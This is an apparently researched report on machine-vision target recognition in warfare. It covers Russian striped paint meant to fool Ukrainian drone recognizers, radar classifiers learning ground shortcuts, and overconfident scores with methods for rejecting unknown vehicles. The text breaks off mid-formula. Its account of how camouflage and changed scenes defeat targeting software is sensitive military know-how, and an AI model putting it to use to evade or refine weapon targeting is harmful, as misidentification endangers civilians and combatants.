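The British navy devised striped paint in the First World War to mislead people judging a ship's course and speed. That history is little help in predicting how the paint affects machine vision, which works differently, as UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* notes. The TNO results do not settle the matter either. Paint leaves a truck's outline intact, as does multi-spectral camouflage, which caused the smallest loss in those tests. But bold stripes also add strong edges, which the TNO test images probably did not contain.

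None of these accounts gives a recognition rate or a strike rate for striped trucks compared with plain ones. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint would not hinder strikes at all, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He offered no data and had an obvious interest in saying so. He and Humphreys could both be right, because people still fly most combat drones and the stripes are unlikely to fool them, as Infobae reported in its Spanish version of an article from *The Economist*. People can spot a striped truck more easily than a green one. Newdick suggests that the paint is meant to defeat the earlier phase, in which software searches for targets on its own.

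Making a recognizer more tolerant of unfamiliar paint carries a risk for civilians. De Cubber gives the example of a recognizer trained on military buses, which should not detect school buses as military. Civilian vehicles also use the roads where Ukraine hunts Russian trucks.

### A developer's estimate

The only figure from the field comes from Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds and deploys semi-autonomous drones. He told Military Times, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets, not more" because of camouflage. He considers it effective in large offensives, where targets are not camouflaged, and says an operator always commands the final strike.

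His estimate deserves some weight because he has an interest in automatic targeting looking good, but it is a spoken estimate with no count behind it. He did not say whether "capture" means finding a vehicle, naming it or locking on to it, or how many of the failures had other causes, such as distance or poor image quality. The article cites Pentagon accuracy figures in support, but the lowest of those are for bad weather and poor visibility. The estimate is in the same direction as the TNO results, but reading the two sets of numbers together would be a mistake.

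### The retraining race

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Developers would need to retrain the software on thousands of images of painted vehicles, he told RFE/RL, but the other side could then change the pattern and restart the cycle. The swirling design may be an early sign of this cycle. The article that Infobae translated also describes any pattern's advantage as temporary, because striped trucks will enter the training data once they are common enough.

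According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Ukrainian developers use small models that they can retrain quickly and run on cheap chips aboard the drone. The training images come from social media, selected military data and companies' own battlefield operations. Brave1, a Ukrainian government body for military technology, says Ukraine is adapting faster than Russia, but it declined to give RFE/RL specifics.

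The TNO experiment suggests that developers may not need thousands of real photographs, because editing software can add paint or covers to vehicles in pictures they already have. Testers can use these edited images too. But the best mix of edited images recovered only 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost to camouflage, and the editing worked poorly for a cover that the software could not draw. Each retrained model also needs testing again, because training that improves results on striped trucks may change results on everything else.

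Newdick doubts that programmers could keep up with an endless series of new patterns. He also points out that drones could learn to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The stripes would then identify a truck as Russian instead of hiding it.

Thermal cameras could shorten the effect further on drones that carry them, because they record heat instead of colour. Newdick expects infrared sensors to have less trouble with the paint, especially at longer wavelengths. In a more guarded comment to France 24, reproduced in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), an analyst at the London defence institute says the outcome depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, on how a drone combines its daylight and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature or accompanies thermal camouflage.

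## What happens when the scene or the sensor's view changes?

A recognizer can fail on a familiar vehicle in its usual paint because the surrounding ground or the sensor's angle differs from the training images. In radar experiments, networks that correctly identified over 95% of vehicles when conditions matched those in training identified fewer than half after such a change, and sometimes fewer than a quarter. This was partly because the networks had learned to recognize the surroundings along with the vehicle.

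### Cues that happen to go with the label

A network can learn to identify a vehicle by the ground around it, just as it can by paint colour. If every image of one vehicle shows wet grass and every image of another shows dry grass, the network can separate the two by the grass alone. Researchers call this reliance on coincidental cues **shortcut learning**. Ordinary testing seldom exposes it because the test images usually come from the same collection and contain the same coincidence.

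The scenes in MSTAR, the 1990s set of radar images of military vehicles, are all flat grassland, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect the radar echo. The ground differs from class to class, while the training and test images of any one class show similar ground. In the standard test, little changes between training and test images except the depression angle, which goes from 17° to 15°. A network can therefore use the texture of the ground, or how much brighter the vehicle is than its surroundings, to tell the classes apart.

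To measure how much networks rely on the ground, Li and colleagues divided each image into vehicle, shadow and ground and computed a Shapley value for each region. Shapley values come from game theory, where they split a joint payoff among players. Here they split the network's score for the correct class among the regions. Suppose an image had only two regions, and the score was 0 with both replaced by noise, 4 with only the ground restored, 6 with only the vehicle restored and 8 with both restored. Restoring the ground adds 4 if done first and 2 if done second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. The vehicle's value is 5, so the ground accounts for 3/8 of the score, or 37.5%. With three regions, the average covers all six possible orders.

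Across eight networks, the ground's share ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the largest share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so accuracy did not reveal the problem. Li and colleagues then rescaled the ground at random, so that the brightness ratio no longer correlated with the class. The ground's share fell, but networks with many parameters still used its texture.

### Recognizing a vehicle that is not in the picture

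In a simpler check, Shaya removed the vehicle from each image and measured how often a network could still name it. MSTAR vehicles sit at the centre of the image, so he cropped each image to 128 by 128 pixels and blanked out the central 96 by 96, leaving a frame 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. Accuracy was 99.1% with whole images and 98.5% with only the central 64 by 64 pixels.

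Researchers had seen the effect before. Shaya reports that in 2018 a network that Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained on the ground alone exceeded 40% accuracy. When Belloni and colleagues removed the ground from the test images, their classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Removing the vehicle instead cut it to 27%. Those two figures are harder to interpret, because a blanked-out region is new to a network trained on whole images. Shaya avoided this by blanking out regions of the training images too.

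His square may have left part of some radar shadows visible, and shadows carry information about shape. He cites work by Heiligers and Huizing in which a network given only the shadows reached 77%. Some of the 73.3% may therefore come from the vehicle.

### A brightness cue

A shortcut can also come from the way software turns radar data into a picture. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, used MSTAR images of the 2S1 howitzer, the BRDM2 armoured vehicle and the ZSU23 anti-aircraft gun, seen at 17° and 30°. They started with display-ready image files from the MSTAR website. In the 30° files, the ground around the BRDM2 is much brighter than the ground around the 2S1. A network reached an average accuracy of 97.2%.

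The researchers then made new, contrast-balanced test images from the raw radar data but left the training images unchanged. Accuracy fell to 65.3%. When they trained the network on balanced images from the start, accuracy averaged 88.5% over ten runs, ranging from 85.4% to 93.2%.

The three vehicles and the MSTAR recordings stayed the same throughout, so changing only the data processing lowered the network's score by about 32 points. Geng and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing brightness cue, but balancing the contrast also changes the vehicle's pixels, so their unfamiliar look could account for part of it. The network that scored 88.5% was trained and tested on images processed the same way, so that result does not show that it would work on images processed in a third way.

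Geng and colleagues also cut vehicles out of MSTAR images and pasted them onto other ground from the same campaign, including roads, trees and car parks. According to Shaya, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% when the ground was changed only in the test images. Training on varied ground largely prevented this drop, though the replacement patches came from the same radar as the originals.

### ATRNet-STAR

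Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR, a collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types, to replace MSTAR, on which networks now score near 99%. A drone-mounted radar recorded the vehicles in five kinds of scene at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. *ATRNet-STAR* gives the total as 194,324 images, but Shaya notes that this counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. Counting each image once leaves about 97,000, still nearly seven times MSTAR's 14,557. Collection took eight people six months, and labelling took another 14 people about four months, which helps explain why such sets are rare.

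The researchers tested ten classification methods under the same conditions as in training, and again with one condition changed. The table gives the percent accuracy of ConvNeXt, a network first trained on photographs, and of the best method in each test. Guessing would give 2.5%.

| What changed | Training images | Test images | ConvNeXt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Random 70% of the images | The other 30% | 96.0 | 96.4 |
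| Radar frequency | X band (9.6 GHz) | Ku band (14.6 GHz) | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| Polarization, the orientation of the radar waves | One setting | The other three | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| Direction the vehicle faces | 0° to 60° | 60° to 360° | 21.1 | 29.0 |
| Scene | Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland | 16.5 | 33.6 |

The matched test is easy because a random split puts nearly identical images of the same vehicle, taken from neighbouring directions, into both the training and the test set. The other tests had less training data, but that does not seem to explain their lower scores, since ConvNeXt still reached 88.4% on the frequency test with only about 28,000 training images, compared with 68,000 for the matched test. The scene test is deliberately severe, since the networks were trained only on open ground and then tested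 among buildings and trees. A recognizer trained on a mixture of scenes would probably lose less accuracy.

Shaya repeated the scene test with his own controls. His ConvNeXt was right on 96.8% of held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% of images from new scenes. With the vehicle blanked out, a network still scored 75.6% on the training scenes but only 6.9% on the new ones, so what it had learned about the ground did not help there. With everything except a square around the vehicle blanked out, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the ground in the full images had been misleading the network.

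However, removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. One reason may be that the square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle only 45, so about two-thirds of what remained was still ground. The vehicle's image also changes in a cluttered scene. Buildings and trees cast radar shadows that hide part of it, and echoes from tall objects can land on top of it because radar places echoes according to their distance. Neither study separates these effects, so it is unknown how much of the loss is due to shortcuts.

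More radar data in pre-training did not help. SARATR-X, a model pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the ground more than ConvNeXt did. With the vehicle blanked out, it was right on 79.2% of MSTAR images, compared with 73.3% for ConvNeXt, and its accuracy on the new scenes was only 16.8%. Shaya suggests that SARATR-X's pre-training teaches it to model terrain well, but he has not tested this. The best scene result in the official benchmark, 33.6%, came from a network that also learns to outline the vehicle.

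ATRNet-STAR and the study by Li and colleagues come from the same university. So does *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that lists unseen imaging conditions among the things a working system must handle. Shaya's separate runs are therefore an important check, and they confirm that performance collapses in new scenes. They do not confirm the ranking of the networks, since ConvNeXt beat SARATR-X in his test and lost to it in the official one.

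### How far a viewing angle can stretch

On flat ground, the length of a radar shadow is the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle. A vehicle 2 metres high casts a shadow about 7.5 metres long at 15° and 1.2 metres long at 60°. The parts of the vehicle that reflect most strongly also change, so images taken at the two angles may have little in common. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that an experimental US Air Force recognizer also did badly when the viewing angle changed.

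Shaya measured how accuracy changed with the gap between training and test angles, using 230 training images per vehicle type throughout. At the angles they had trained on, his networks usually classified 70% to 90% of images correctly. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. On images taken at 45°, a network trained only at 30° reached 71.0%, while one trained at both 15° and 30° reached 63.9%. The extra angles might help with more training images, but he did not test this.

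Real image libraries are uneven, with many angles for some vehicles and few for others. Shaya imitated this by using images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and of the other 10 types at only one. He then tested at the angle the 10 types lacked, rotating the groups so that every type was at some point among those missing an angle.

| Training angle of the incomplete types | Test angle | Accuracy if no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on incomplete types if the 30 others do | Images of incomplete types that received the label of one of the 30 |
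|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° | 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15° | 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

At wide gaps, the network did worse on the incomplete types than it would have if every type had been incomplete. This happened because only the 30 complete types appeared at the test angle in training, so the network learned to treat the look of that angle as evidence for one of them. It was right on 69% to 86% of images of the complete types, and a tester who checked only those would think it competent at that angle.

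The gaps in an army's library would probably be in its images of an opponent's vehicles, because it can photograph its own from every side but has to use whatever it can get of the opponent's. Shaya's proposed remedy doesn't require a better network. A radar system records its own depression angle, so software could compare that angle with the nearest one in the library for each candidate type and pass the image to an analyst if the difference is large. No similar number exists for how unfamiliar a scene is.

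### The Maven figures

Few accuracy figures for fielded military systems are public. Those that journalists quote most often concern Maven, which the Pentagon began in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Maven now combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other data, and marks possible targets for its users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026).

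Air Force Times reported in 2026 that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. It attributed the figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The Bloomberg article opens with a 2020 exercise in which soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps destroyed an old tank that the software had picked out, as reproduced in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

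Air Force Times does not give a false-alarm rate or say how many images the test used, which objects they showed, what counted as correct, or whether the analysts saw the same images. The fall to below 30% fits the pattern of the radar experiments, but fog or snow also hides things from people, and there is no figure for analysts in the same conditions. It is therefore unclear how much of the loss came from unfamiliar scenes and how much from poor images.

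*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, gives a clearer case of a changed scene. The models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The figures are second-hand and come without a definition of success. Jungle also hides people better than open ground does, which may explain part of the drop.

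Any single percentage for Maven describes one version of the software in one place. In its first trials in 2017, the system was right about 60% of the time after a few days and about 80% after just over a week and several software updates, according to a press report that UAS Vision reposted. The 60% published in 2024 probably matches the early figure by coincidence, since the tasks and models differed. More than 100,000 personnel now use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and the 2024 percentages may be a poor guide to the models they are using.

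## Do confidence scores warn of novel inputs?

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target recognizer. The software first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost straight above. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the software was right about 25% of the time but rated itself right 90% of the time. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

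The account is based on his spoken remarks, and no data from the test seem to be public. He did not say how many images the test used, what counted as a correct answer, or whether the 90% was an average of the software's scores. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Military Times later wrote that the 25% came from "real conditions", but the original report mentions only the second sensor.

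In published experiments, confidence scores tend to fall on unfamiliar images, but often by too little to distinguish them from familiar ones. In some radar tests, unknown objects received higher scores than known ones.

### What the score measures

A recognizer's confidence score is usually the largest output of the softmax. For raw class scores *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the output for class *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)).

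Because only the differences between raw scores matter, 4, 1 and 0 give the first class 0.936, and so do 1, −2 and −3. The second set might come from an image with weaker evidence for every class, but the softmax discards that information. (Energy scores, a purpose-built rejection method, keep it.)

Training also pushes the scores upward. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its penalty by raising the score of the correct class. Raising that score from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the answer. In their tests on photographs from 100 classes, the average score of a 5-layer network of an old design closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average score was well above its accuracy.

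A different training method can lower the scores instead. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained a radar recognizer with label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class below 1. With their settings, the targets for five classes were 0.68 for the correct class and 0.08 for each of the others. A network that matched these targets exactly would report 68% confidence for a vehicle it always identified correctly.

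### Calibration, and why it does not travel

A recognizer is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of 100 predictions that score 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the predictions into bins by score, take the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

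ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − average scoreₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in bin *m* and *n* is the total. Suppose half the predictions average 0.95 and are right 85% of the time, and the other half average 0.65 and are right 60% of the time. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.075. The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the overall average score and the overall accuracy. If Simpson's 90% was an average score, the ECE in the Air Force test was therefore at least 0.65.

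A recognizer can have a low ECE even if its scores don't help anyone find its errors. One that is right 70% of the time and gives every object a score of 0.70 has an ECE of zero, but nobody can use those scores to tell which labels are wrong.

Developers can improve calibration after training with temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommend. This method divides all raw scores by one number, the temperature, before the softmax. With a temperature of 2, the raw scores 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence score drops from 0.936 to 0.736. The order of the classes stays the same, so the label doesn't change. Developers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labeled validation images. On most of the datasets that Guo and colleagues tried, temperature scaling calibrated the scores surprisingly well.

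Temperature scaling assumes that later images come from the same distribution as the validation images. The temperature is fitted to how often the network was right at each score on those images. From a new angle, some features of a vehicle may still produce the same high raw scores even though the label is wrong far more often, and the fitted temperature doesn't adjust for the change. To correct it, developers would need labelled images from the new conditions, which they lack. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) finds the same fault in methods meant for moving a model to a new setting, which rely on an overly optimistic estimate of accuracy there because they are based on data from the old setting.

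In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly calibration degrades as test images are distorted. They distorted images from two photograph collections, the 10-class CIFAR-10 and the 1,000-class ImageNet, in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. They then compared plain softmax scores with temperature scaling, dropout (averaging many passes through a network with random parts switched off) and an ensemble that averages ten separately trained networks. The table gives the ECE for the median distortion and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the distortions exceeded.

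| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped, but its error grew sharply as the distortions became stronger. Ensembles performed best under distortion but need ten times the computation of a single network, which matters on a drone's cheap chip, though Ovadia and colleagues got most of the benefit from five networks.

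Those tests used classifiers. Detectors have a further problem because they use the confidence score to decide which objects to report. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors moved to new settings, notes that their scores can be too low as well as too high, and that the error can vary with an object's class, size and position in the image. Scores that are too low make the detector discard correct detections, so poor calibration can cause missed vehicles.

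Newer models may be less prone to overconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current-generation models tend to give confidence scores that are too low on familiar photographs and become better calibrated, or slightly overconfident, when the photographs change. Older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. Part of the newer models' advantage may come from two errors offsetting each other, since a score that starts too low gets closer to the model's actual accuracy when that accuracy falls.

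The result does not seem to hold for overhead images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models pre-trained on large collections of such images by adding artificial cloud and sensor noise. Calibration became much worse, always towards overconfidence. Letting the models abstain when their scores were low didn't help, because many of the wrong answers had high scores. Overhead images are more like military surveillance images than everyday photographs are, so this study is probably the better guide for target recognizers.

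### Confidence far from the training data

A network's confidence scores can rise as its input becomes less like the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a common type of network, whose scores move towards certainty in one class rather than an even split among the classes.

The proof concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through (on) and replace negative ones with zero (off). As long as the same units stay on, each raw class score is a linear function of the pixel values, so it changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line. There are finitely many on/off patterns, and each applies to one connected region of possible inputs.

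If all the pixel values of an image are multiplied by a growing factor, the input eventually stays in one region, and each raw score then changes at its own constant rate. One class ends up with the highest score, its lead over the others grows without limit, and its softmax output approaches 1. For example, doubling raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 raises the confidence score from 0.936 to 0.997. Temperature scaling only delays the effect, because a gap that grows without limit still does so after it is divided by a fixed number.

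The theorem covers networks that combine ReLUs or leaky ReLUs with ordinary layers, but not transformers, which multiply parts of the input by one another. It also requires that no two classes have exactly the same rate in the final region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Most importantly, the inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images.

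They therefore tested whether the effect appears within the range of real pixels. They took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until the network's score reached 99.9%. The typical factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for the other three networks. The researchers then forced the values back into the permitted range. Depending on the network, between 98.7% and 99.9% of these noise images still scored above 95%.

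Recognizers won't encounter scaled-up noise in the field, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often an unknown lorry will get a high score. They do show that scores are not guaranteed to fall as inputs become stranger. The flaw comes from the network's design, and not all classifiers share it. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, an older type that compares each input with stored examples, give nearly equal scores to all classes far from the training data.

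Training a network to give every class the same score on noise images helped only partly. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average confidence score on pictures of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, but on pictures of everyday objects from CIFAR-100, a related collection, it stayed at 0.76. The CIFAR-100 objects look much more like the training classes than house numbers do, just as a new armoured vehicle would look like the vehicles a recognizer was trained on.

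### How well scores separate known from unknown

Unfamiliar images usually score lower on average. In Hein and colleagues' tests, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on new images of its own classes and between 0.74 and 0.80 on images from four other collections. How well the score works as a warning depends on how much the scores of the two groups overlap. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) describes some overlap as likely in general.

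The standard measure of overlap is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen known object gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one. A value of 100% means perfect separation, 50% is no better than chance, and a value below 50% means the unknown objects tend to score higher.

Confidence scores can have a fairly high AUROC and still miss most unfamiliar inputs. The CIFAR-10 network reached an AUROC of 85% to 87% against the four other collections, but a threshold that kept 95% of the familiar images also let through 67% to 78% of the unfamiliar ones.

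Results on other photographs vary widely. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) reports an AUROC of 93% for softmax scores on African animals and 91% on Swedish ones. The score can't be judged apart from the network that produces it, because in *Open Horizons* (2025) its AUROC was 84% with image features from CLIP, a vision-language model, but 60% and 66% with features from two other pre-trained networks.

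Lee and Kim show that, for military vehicles in radar images, how well confidence scores flag unknown types also depends on which types are missing from training. They trained a network on five of the ten MSTAR vehicles (the 2S1, BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60 and BTR70) and tested it on all ten. The scores separated the known vehicles from the unknown ones well. When they trained on the other five instead (the D7 bulldozer, the T62 and T72 tanks, the ZIL131 lorry and the ZSU23 anti-aircraft gun), the scores of known and unknown vehicles overlapped much more.

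Lee and Kim picked the best threshold in each case by looking at the scores of the unknown vehicles, which a user in the field can't do. Their test was also easier than field use because the radar viewed the test vehicles from nearly the same depression angle as the training vehicles, so only the class was new. In the field, known vehicles under netting or at unfamiliar angles would probably score lower too, and their scores would overlap more with those of unknown vehicles.

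In the most recent test on radar images, *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) used two public collections of images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels, one with a resolution of about 1.5 metres and the other about 20 metres. They withheld one ship type at a time, trained classifiers on the other two, and repeated this with six pre-trained networks. The table gives the best result among the six in each case. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two known types, so guessing would give 50%.

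| Collection | Withheld type | Balanced accuracy on known types | AUROC of softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip (1.5 m) | Cargo | 92.6% | 62.9% |
| FUSARShip (1.5 m) | Fishing | 88.7% | 42.1% |
| FUSARShip (1.5 m) | Tanker | 70.5% | 42.5% |
| OpenSARShip (20 m) | Cargo | 74.3% | 45.8% |
| OpenSARShip (20 m) | Fishing | 61.2% | 75.0% |
| OpenSARShip (20 m) | Tanker | 67.8% | 58.4% |

In three of the six cases, even the best network did worse than chance. The look-alike effect may explain this. If a network can separate cargo ships from fishing boats by size alone, it gives a tanker a high score as a cargo ship because the tanker is clearly not a fishing boat. A network that recognized the known types well could still fail this way. With fishing vessels withheld from FUSARShip, balanced accuracy on the other two types was 88.7%, yet the unknown vessels tended to get higher scores than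 the known ones.

Awais and colleagues also measured how much the output changed over ten passes with random parts of the final classifier switched off, a form of dropout that takes little compute. The best AUROC in each case was between 49% and 52%, which is about chance. They expected this because the large pre-trained network that feeds the classifier stayed the same on every pass. Scores based on distance from the training images beat softmax in four of the six cases.

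The paper defines AUROC in two slightly different ways, as separating unknown from known ships and as separating wrong from right answers. The two overlap heavily because every label given to an unknown ship is wrong, but the exact figures deserve some caution. The ships are also civil types, and there are only three classes. Still, the spread from 42% to 75% matches Lee and Kim's finding that success with one set of unknown types does not predict success with another.

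### What a displayed percentage tells an operator

Guo and colleagues remark that people have a natural intuition for probabilities, so an operator who sees "tank, 90%" will probably assume that nine in ten such reports are right. If the recognizer is well calibrated, that rate holds for the validation images as a group. It isn't specific to the object on the screen, and it no longer holds when the mix of objects changes.

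Suppose a recognizer labels 100 vehicles of known types "tank" with a score of 0.9, and 90 of them are tanks. It then gives the same label and score to 50 vehicles of an unlisted type. Now only 60% of its tank reports are right (90 of 150), but the score is still 0.9. No adjustment made beforehand could prevent this, because the correct score depends on how many unlisted vehicles appear, which nobody knows in advance.

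The reporting threshold may also hide the low scores that would give a useful warning. The unknown vehicles still shown on the screen are those that score as high as known ones.

An operator can sometimes catch the error by looking at the image. In clear daylight video, they can see that a "tank" is a bus, whatever the score. Few people can read radar images, so there the operator has to rely more on the score.

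*Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) proposes an alternative to confidence scores, an "identifiability" score that would help users decide whether to trust a label. It is based on how similar and how dissimilar an object is to the known classes.

Accepting only high scores is a simpler remedy, but it offers limited protection. In one of Ovadia and colleagues' tests, classifiers had to identify bacteria from their genetic sequences, with 10 known classes and 60 unknown ones. They were right about 80% of the time on the known classes. When the test mixed known and unknown bacteria, fewer than 65% of the predictions that scored 0.9 or higher were right, even with the best method.

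## How well do methods built to reject unknown targets work?

Confidence scores let many unknown vehicles through, so researchers have developed methods specifically to decide whether an object belongs to any known class. In tests with withheld military vehicles, these methods rejected between about a fifth and nearly all of the unknown images. The results seem to have depended at least as much on which vehicles were withheld as on which method was used.

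OpenMax, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance are applied to an already trained network. Each computes a number for an object from the network's internal values and compares it with a threshold. Another method, training on sample outliers, changes the network.

### OpenMax: class centres and a fitted tail

OpenMax replaces the softmax with a version that has an extra "unknown" class. Developers first run the training images through the network and average the outputs for each class, using only images that the network classified correctly. This average is the centre of the class. They then measure how far each image lies from its centre and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances (the tail). The fit gives each class a scale λ and a shape κ. For a new object at distance *d* from a class centre, the weight

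*w* = exp(−(*d*/λ)^κ)

is roughly the chance that a real member of the class would lie at least that far out. The software multiplies the raw score of the leading class by *w*, gives the remainder to the unknown class, and applies the softmax. In the full method it also adjusts the next few classes, less strongly.

Suppose the raw scores for tank, infantry fighting vehicle and lorry are 4, 1 and 0, and only one real tank in four would lie as far from the tank centre as this object. The tank's score is cut to a quarter, from 4 to 1, and the unknown class receives the other 3. The softmax then gives 0.76 to "unknown" and 0.10 to "tank", so the software rejects the object. The ordinary softmax would have called it a tank with a score of 0.94.

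The tail is hard to fit with little data. The TNO training set had 24 photographs of each vehicle type, so a tail of 20 images would include most of the class, not just its extremes.

### The energy score

The softmax discards the overall size of the raw scores, and the energy score keeps it:

*S* = log(exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)).

A higher energy score means more evidence for the known classes taken together. (Papers often put a minus sign in front, so familiar objects have low energy.) For raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials add up to 54.6 + 2.7 + 1 = 58.3, whose logarithm is 4.07. Raw scores of 1, −2 and −3 give 1.07. Both sets have a top softmax score of 0.936, but with an energy threshold of 3, the recognizer would accept the first object and reject the second.

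The energy score can reject only unknown objects that look little like any known class. An unlisted howitzer with raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 has an energy score of 4.14, because it provides strong evidence for "tank" and some for "infantry fighting vehicle". That is slightly higher than the first object's score, so any threshold that accepts the first object also accepts the howitzer.

### Mahalanobis distance

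The Mahalanobis distance also measures how far an object lies from each class, but adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. As Lee and Kim describe it, the method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Developers compute the mean feature vector μ of each class and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For an object with features *f*, the squared distance is

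*D*² = (*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ).

The software measures the object's distance to the nearest class and rejects the object if that distance exceeds a threshold. Suppose there are two unrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 5. An object that differs from the class mean by 4 units in only the first feature has a distance of 4. One that differs by 4 units in only the second has a distance of 0.8, because members of the class often vary that much in that feature.

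Estimating the covariance takes many images. ResNet-18, a widely used small network, produces 512 features per image. A 512-by-512 covariance matrix estimated from the TNO set's 360 photographs would have no inverse, so developers would have to simplify the matrix or use fewer features.

Distances to known types also help only if the network places unknown vehicles away from those types. Lee and Kim trained a network on five MSTAR vehicles and plotted its features for radar images in two dimensions. The known types formed clusters around the edge, while the unknown vehicles spread through the middle and partly overlapped the clusters. Such plots distort distances, so this one is only an illustration. Lee and Kim propose subtracting the features of known images from those of the new image, so that echoes from similar ground partly cancel out.

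A Gaussian mixture describes data with a sum of several bell curves instead of one. In 2024 researchers fitted such mixtures to the internal values of radar recognizers and tested them on SAMPLE+, a radar collection with tasks for rejecting ground clutter and confusers (non-targets that resemble targets). The mixtures beat the baseline by more than 10 percentage points without using any clutter or confusers in training. The gain alone isn't enough to determine how many confusers the method still accepted as targets.

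### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure gives the network examples of things outside its class list during training. For known vehicles, the penalty is the usual −log(*p*) of the correct class. For outliers, the target is an even split among the *k* known classes. The program minimizes

average of [−log *p* of the correct class] over known images + λ × average of [−(1/*k*)(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₖ)] over outliers,

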